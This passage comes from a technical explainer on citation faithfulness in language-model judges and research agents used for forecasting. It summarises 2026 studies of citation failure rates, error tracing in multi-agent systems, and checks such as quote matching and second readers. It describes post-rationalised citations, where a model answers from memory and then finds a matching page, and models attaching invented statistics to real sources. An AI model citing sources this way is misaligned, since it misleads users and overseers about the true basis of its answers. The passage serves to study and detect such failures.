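| Post-rationalised | A deadline of ten days, but the judge took the figure from memory and then found a page to match |

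Most checks look only at whether the page supports the claim, so they would pass the post-rationalised citation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this isn't enough. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page influenced it. (Their use of "unfaithful" is therefore broader than the one in the table.)

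Researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. After the model had answered questions with citations, they copied short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of other documents that gave no facts to go with them, and had the model answer again. It cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited. The model often seems to have matched words instead of finding a source for its answer. The 57 percent is a share of these altered documents, not of the model's ordinary citations.

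A post-rationalised citation may do little harm when the claim is a simple fact, because the page does support it. In a forecast, such a citation hides that the judge would have given the same probability whatever it found. Removing or reversing the evidence, as described earlier, can reveal this.

### How often do citations fail?

Recent studies report failure rates from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent, partly because researchers count different things. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (*Verified Misguidance*, 2026) had ten models answer 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026) checked research reports by 14 models. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues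 (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) studied reports from three open-source research systems.

| Study | Grader | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Automated pipeline | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |
| | | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | The sentence distorts the page or has no basis in it | 12–45%, depending on the model |
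| Onweller and colleagues, 11 commercial models | A language model | The page contradicts the claim, lacks it or leaves it uncertain | 23–61% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | The claim has no citation, or its citations don't support it | 41–93% |

The Google figures are low partly because the pipeline compared each claim with every page the summary cited, so a claim passed even if its supporting page was cited somewhere else in the summary. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for a substantial share of claims, the support was on a cited page other than the one attached to the claim. Onweller and colleagues used a stricter method, applying each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the page may never have been meant to support.

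Only the Google study gives a separate figure for contradictions, which were much rarer than missing support. Unsupported claims aren't always false. Many of those in the Google study came from Google's own weather data, which the cited pages didn't contain.

A working link is a poor sign that the cited page supports the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' test, at least 94 percent of the commercial models' links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on the right subject. But the pages the best model cited supported only 77 percent of its claims.

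Citations became less reliable when models could search more. When the team raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. The models may have mixed up facts from different pages, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. On FABench, models that opened more pages gained more accuracy from search, so a long search may improve a forecast while making its citations less reliable.

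A judge can also cite a poor source accurately. In Seo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42 percent of citations but chose an unsuitable type of source in only 8 percent. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12 percent but chose an unsuitable type in 30 percent. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but some accurately cited the US National Institutes of Health, while others cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support the models' claims.

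Even a low error rate adds up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13.1 percent of citations and gave 12.7 citations per answer on average. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be about

1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 = 0.83

The measured share was 63 percent, so the errors probably cluster in certain answers. How much a bad citation harms a judge's forecast depends on whether that citation decides the forecast.

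### Where did the error begin?

A research system often divides its work among several language-model agents. Searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from those summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Any of these steps can introduce an error, and a reader sees only the report.

To find the source of an error, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with what that agent received. For a sentence in the report, GPT-5 mini makes up to four checks:

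1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It checks whether the sentence has a citation of its own. If not, the agent dropped it.
4. It keeps only passages whose citations the sentence also gives. If these don't support the sentence, its citations are incomplete.

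If the sentence passes every check, the method follows the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeats the process. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

In one case, a search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and other groups. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. A researcher agent repeated part of it and added links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated that part with the same links. Both agents had reported their input accurately, so only tracing the claim back to the search summary revealed the error.

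In another case, a researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income. The cited press release supported the investment figure, but the percentage came from other pages that the researcher didn't cite.

| System | Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake | Report errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among report errors |
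|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 31% | 85% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 17% | 53% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 93% | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit ran on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, which often attached invented statistics to real sources. The orchestrators in the other systems used stronger models, and their errors were mostly lost or misplaced citations.

The method may attribute too many errors to the orchestrator. It works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds, so an orchestrator's mistake can hide an earlier one. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 71 percent of their sampled sentences, but the method attributed only 15 percent of report errors to them. On a sample of 50 sentences, the grader chose the same error type as human annotators only 76 percent of the time.

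Agents that worked from one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, between 1 and 15 percent. AI-Q's search summaries, which combined several documents, had mistakes in 62 percent of sentences. The team therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and citation accuracy rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information increased the share of supported claims about as much but improved citation accuracy less. The test had only 50 questions, so the gain in supported claims could be partly chance, but using the original snippets is an easy change. The tenant's judge could likewise pass the ordinance's own words to the final step.

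### An old rule taken as current

Some misreadings are especially harmful in forecasts. A quotation can be accurate, for example, but come from a rule that no longer applies.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used technical standards for the internet, whose publisher records which document replaced which. A judge read an answer that cited an old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs it also got a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed the old standards in those cases as still in force.

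The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had enough evidence to catch most of the errors, but they relied on the record instead. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed by relying on the record. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

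A city's list of amendments may be out of date in the same way. The tenant's judge could compare the versions of the ordinance before it reads the list, then investigate any differences that the list doesn't match. The judge's memory would be a weak check on the list. Ahmed and colleagues found that twelve models were nearly perfect on long-settled changes to rules and advice, but on recent changes Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87 percent of the time and a small Qwen model 61 percent.

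### A rule or result from a different case

Legal questions provide clear examples of evidence from the wrong place. *CrossLex* (2026), a test of legal reasoning across jurisdictions, found that models could often identify plausible conclusions for a set of facts but matched them to the wrong jurisdictions. A judge could quote two cities' tenancy rules correctly and still match each conclusion to the wrong city.

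A cited rule can be real and relevant but still not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer citing a real US court rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The answer is too broad, because the limit is 60 days when the federal government is a party. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes a report on Chinese law that claimed a gift of property in a divorce agreement was exempt from the usual right to revoke gifts. The report cited a real article on revoking gifts, but the article didn't contain that exemption and, read alone, pointed to the opposite conclusion.

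In medicine, the equivalent mistake is applying a trial's result to patients the trial excluded, as a model did with the MARVEL and MIRACLE trials.

### Associations, plans and relative risks

A claim can also be stronger than its source. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) sorts such claims into types that matter for forecasts. Some turn an association into a cause, some present a prediction or plan as a current fact, and others turn an estimate into an exact figure. Here are some invented examples for the tenant:

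| The page states | The judge reports |
|---|---|
| Tenants with lawyers lose fewer eviction cases | Hiring a lawyer prevents eviction |
| The landlord plans to replace the boiler in May | The landlord has replaced the boiler |
| Cases usually take two to four months | The case will take three months |

In the first example, tenants with lawyers may simply have stronger cases.

A judge could also confuse a relative risk with an absolute one. Suppose a page correctly states that tenants who withhold rent are three times as likely to face a court case as those who pay. The size of the increase depends on the starting risk:

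increase in risk = starting risk × (relative risk − 1)

If tenants who withhold rent are three times as likely to face a case as tenants who pay, the added risk depends on the starting risk. If 2 percent of paying tenants face a case, withholding rent adds 4 percentage points, for a total of 6 percent. If 20 percent do, it adds 40 points. A judge that reads "three times as likely" as "likely" could be far off. Researchers don't seem to have documented this mistake in a judge that searches for evidence, but it is easy to test for by giving a judge the same relative risk with different starting risks.

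### Three failures in forecasts of public events

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* includes case studies of how models misused the evidence they found. The case studies come from a close reading of eight questions, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common each one is.

**Models gave more weight to a specific rumour than to a newer official statement.** One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September 2026. Every model gave this a probability of 0.40 or less with only the news archive, but four gave it between 0.50 and 0.75 with only web search. Two of those four cited a launch window rumoured on social media. The head of the programme had more recently indicated a launch at the end of 2026 or later, and there was no launch by the deadline. The models may have given the rumour more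 weight because it was more specific. Adding the archive to web search lowered the probabilities from six of the eight models to 0.30 or less.

**Models followed a consensus that proved wrong.** Another question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 0.72 to 0.99, with or without search. Most published forecasts were well above the threshold, and models that found lower ones treated them as unlikely extremes. The film earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Checking the models' citations would not have helped, because they reported the consensus correctly. Allowing for a wider range of results might have helped, since forecasters who use the same information can all be wrong together.

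**Models applied correct evidence to the wrong case.** A third question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Search lowered every model's forecast, to 0.35 or less with both sources. The models found that a gold Trump coin would take months to produce and applied that timeline to all Trump coins. The Mint released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast schedule. No search could have found that schedule, but the models should have given a higher probability to the release of another Trump coin.

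### Why a correct citation can support a wrong prediction

A citation check compares a claim with the cited page. A forecast also depends on whether the claim applies to the action in question, and the page usually can't show that.

Suppose a court report covers 1,000 tenants who withheld rent. The figures are invented.

| Tenants | Number | Sued | Share sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited the rent with the court | 900 | 20 | 2% |
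| Kept the rent | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

If the judge writes that landlords sued 6 percent of tenants who withheld rent, the citation passes every check. But this tenant plans to keep the rent in an ordinary bank account, so the relevant figure is 40 percent. Forecasting 0.06 instead of 0.40 would worsen the expected Brier score by (0.40 − 0.06)² = 0.12, more than most of the gains from search described earlier. If the report gave only the overall rate, the judge would have to estimate how much this tenant's risk differs from it or look for another source.

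*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) shows that checking whether cited papers support a model's claims reveals little about its choice of sources. A small model wrote research summaries from either the papers experts had cited on the topic or papers it found by search. With 1,500 characters of each paper, an automated grader found that the cited paper supported 58 percent of claims in both conditions. But the summaries based on search cited about 40 percent of the papers the experts had used, compared with 60 percent for the summaries based on the experts' papers.

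### Matching the quoted words

The simplest check is to make the judge quote the passage it relies on and have a program search the cited page for those exact words. This catches invented quotations and citations to the wrong page, and it takes almost no compute.

A genuine quotation can mislead a judge if it leaves out the next sentence. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4 to 6 percent of snippets extracted from single pages had lost important context. In the tenant example, the missing context could be the deposit condition.

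A longer extract can help the judge. When Chaganti used 1,500 characters from each paper instead of 400, the share of supported claims rose from 45 to 58 percent with retrieved papers and from 37 to 58 percent with the experts' papers. Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger models may benefit less.

### Asking a second reader

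A second model can read the cited page and decide whether it supports the claim. The system in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) does this for scientific summaries. If the cited passage doesn't support a claim, the system looks for one that does and cites it instead. If it finds none, it marks the claim for a person to check. Changing the citation makes the claim easier to verify, but the new passage may have had no influence on what the first model wrote, which would make the citation post-rationalised. For a forecast, it would be safer to run the judge again with the correct passage.

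The second reader can also make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can spot altered citations in US court documents. Its preliminary experiments suggest that models find it even harder to notice that a cited case has been replaced with a closely connected one than to notice a citation to the wrong page. The paper notes that a missed error gives the reader false reassurance.

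Letting the two models discuss the answer may not solve this. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that groups of open models agreed too early in 71 percent of failed debates, compared with 20 percent of successful ones. Increasing the group from three to seven models did not significantly reduce failures, but access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of factual questions from 75 to 36 percent. A second reader will probably be more useful if it reads the source before it sees the first judge's verdict.

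### Stating how the source's case differs

Neither of these checks asks whether the evidence applies to the action. A developer can require the judge to compare the source's cases with the present one before it gives a probability. For the court report, the comparison might look like this:

| Feature | Tenants in the report | This tenant | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld rent | 90 percent deposited it with the court | Will keep it in a bank account | Much higher |
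| Reason | Any repair | No heating | Unclear |
| Year | 2023 | 2026 | None, unless the rules have changed |

*CompareDR* (2026), a test that compares research reports, uses a related method. Its grader records what each source supports, the limits of that support, and conditions such as dates and scale. It also judges separately whether a claim is true and whether the cited source supports it.

The best evidence for such comparisons comes from the clinical trial tests described earlier, in which adjusting for one difference at a time worked better than giving the model the past trials alone. This suggests that the judge should estimate how much each difference changes the forecast, not just list the differences. Nobody seems to have tested this on advice like the tenant's, where the judge may have no past cases to base those estimates on.
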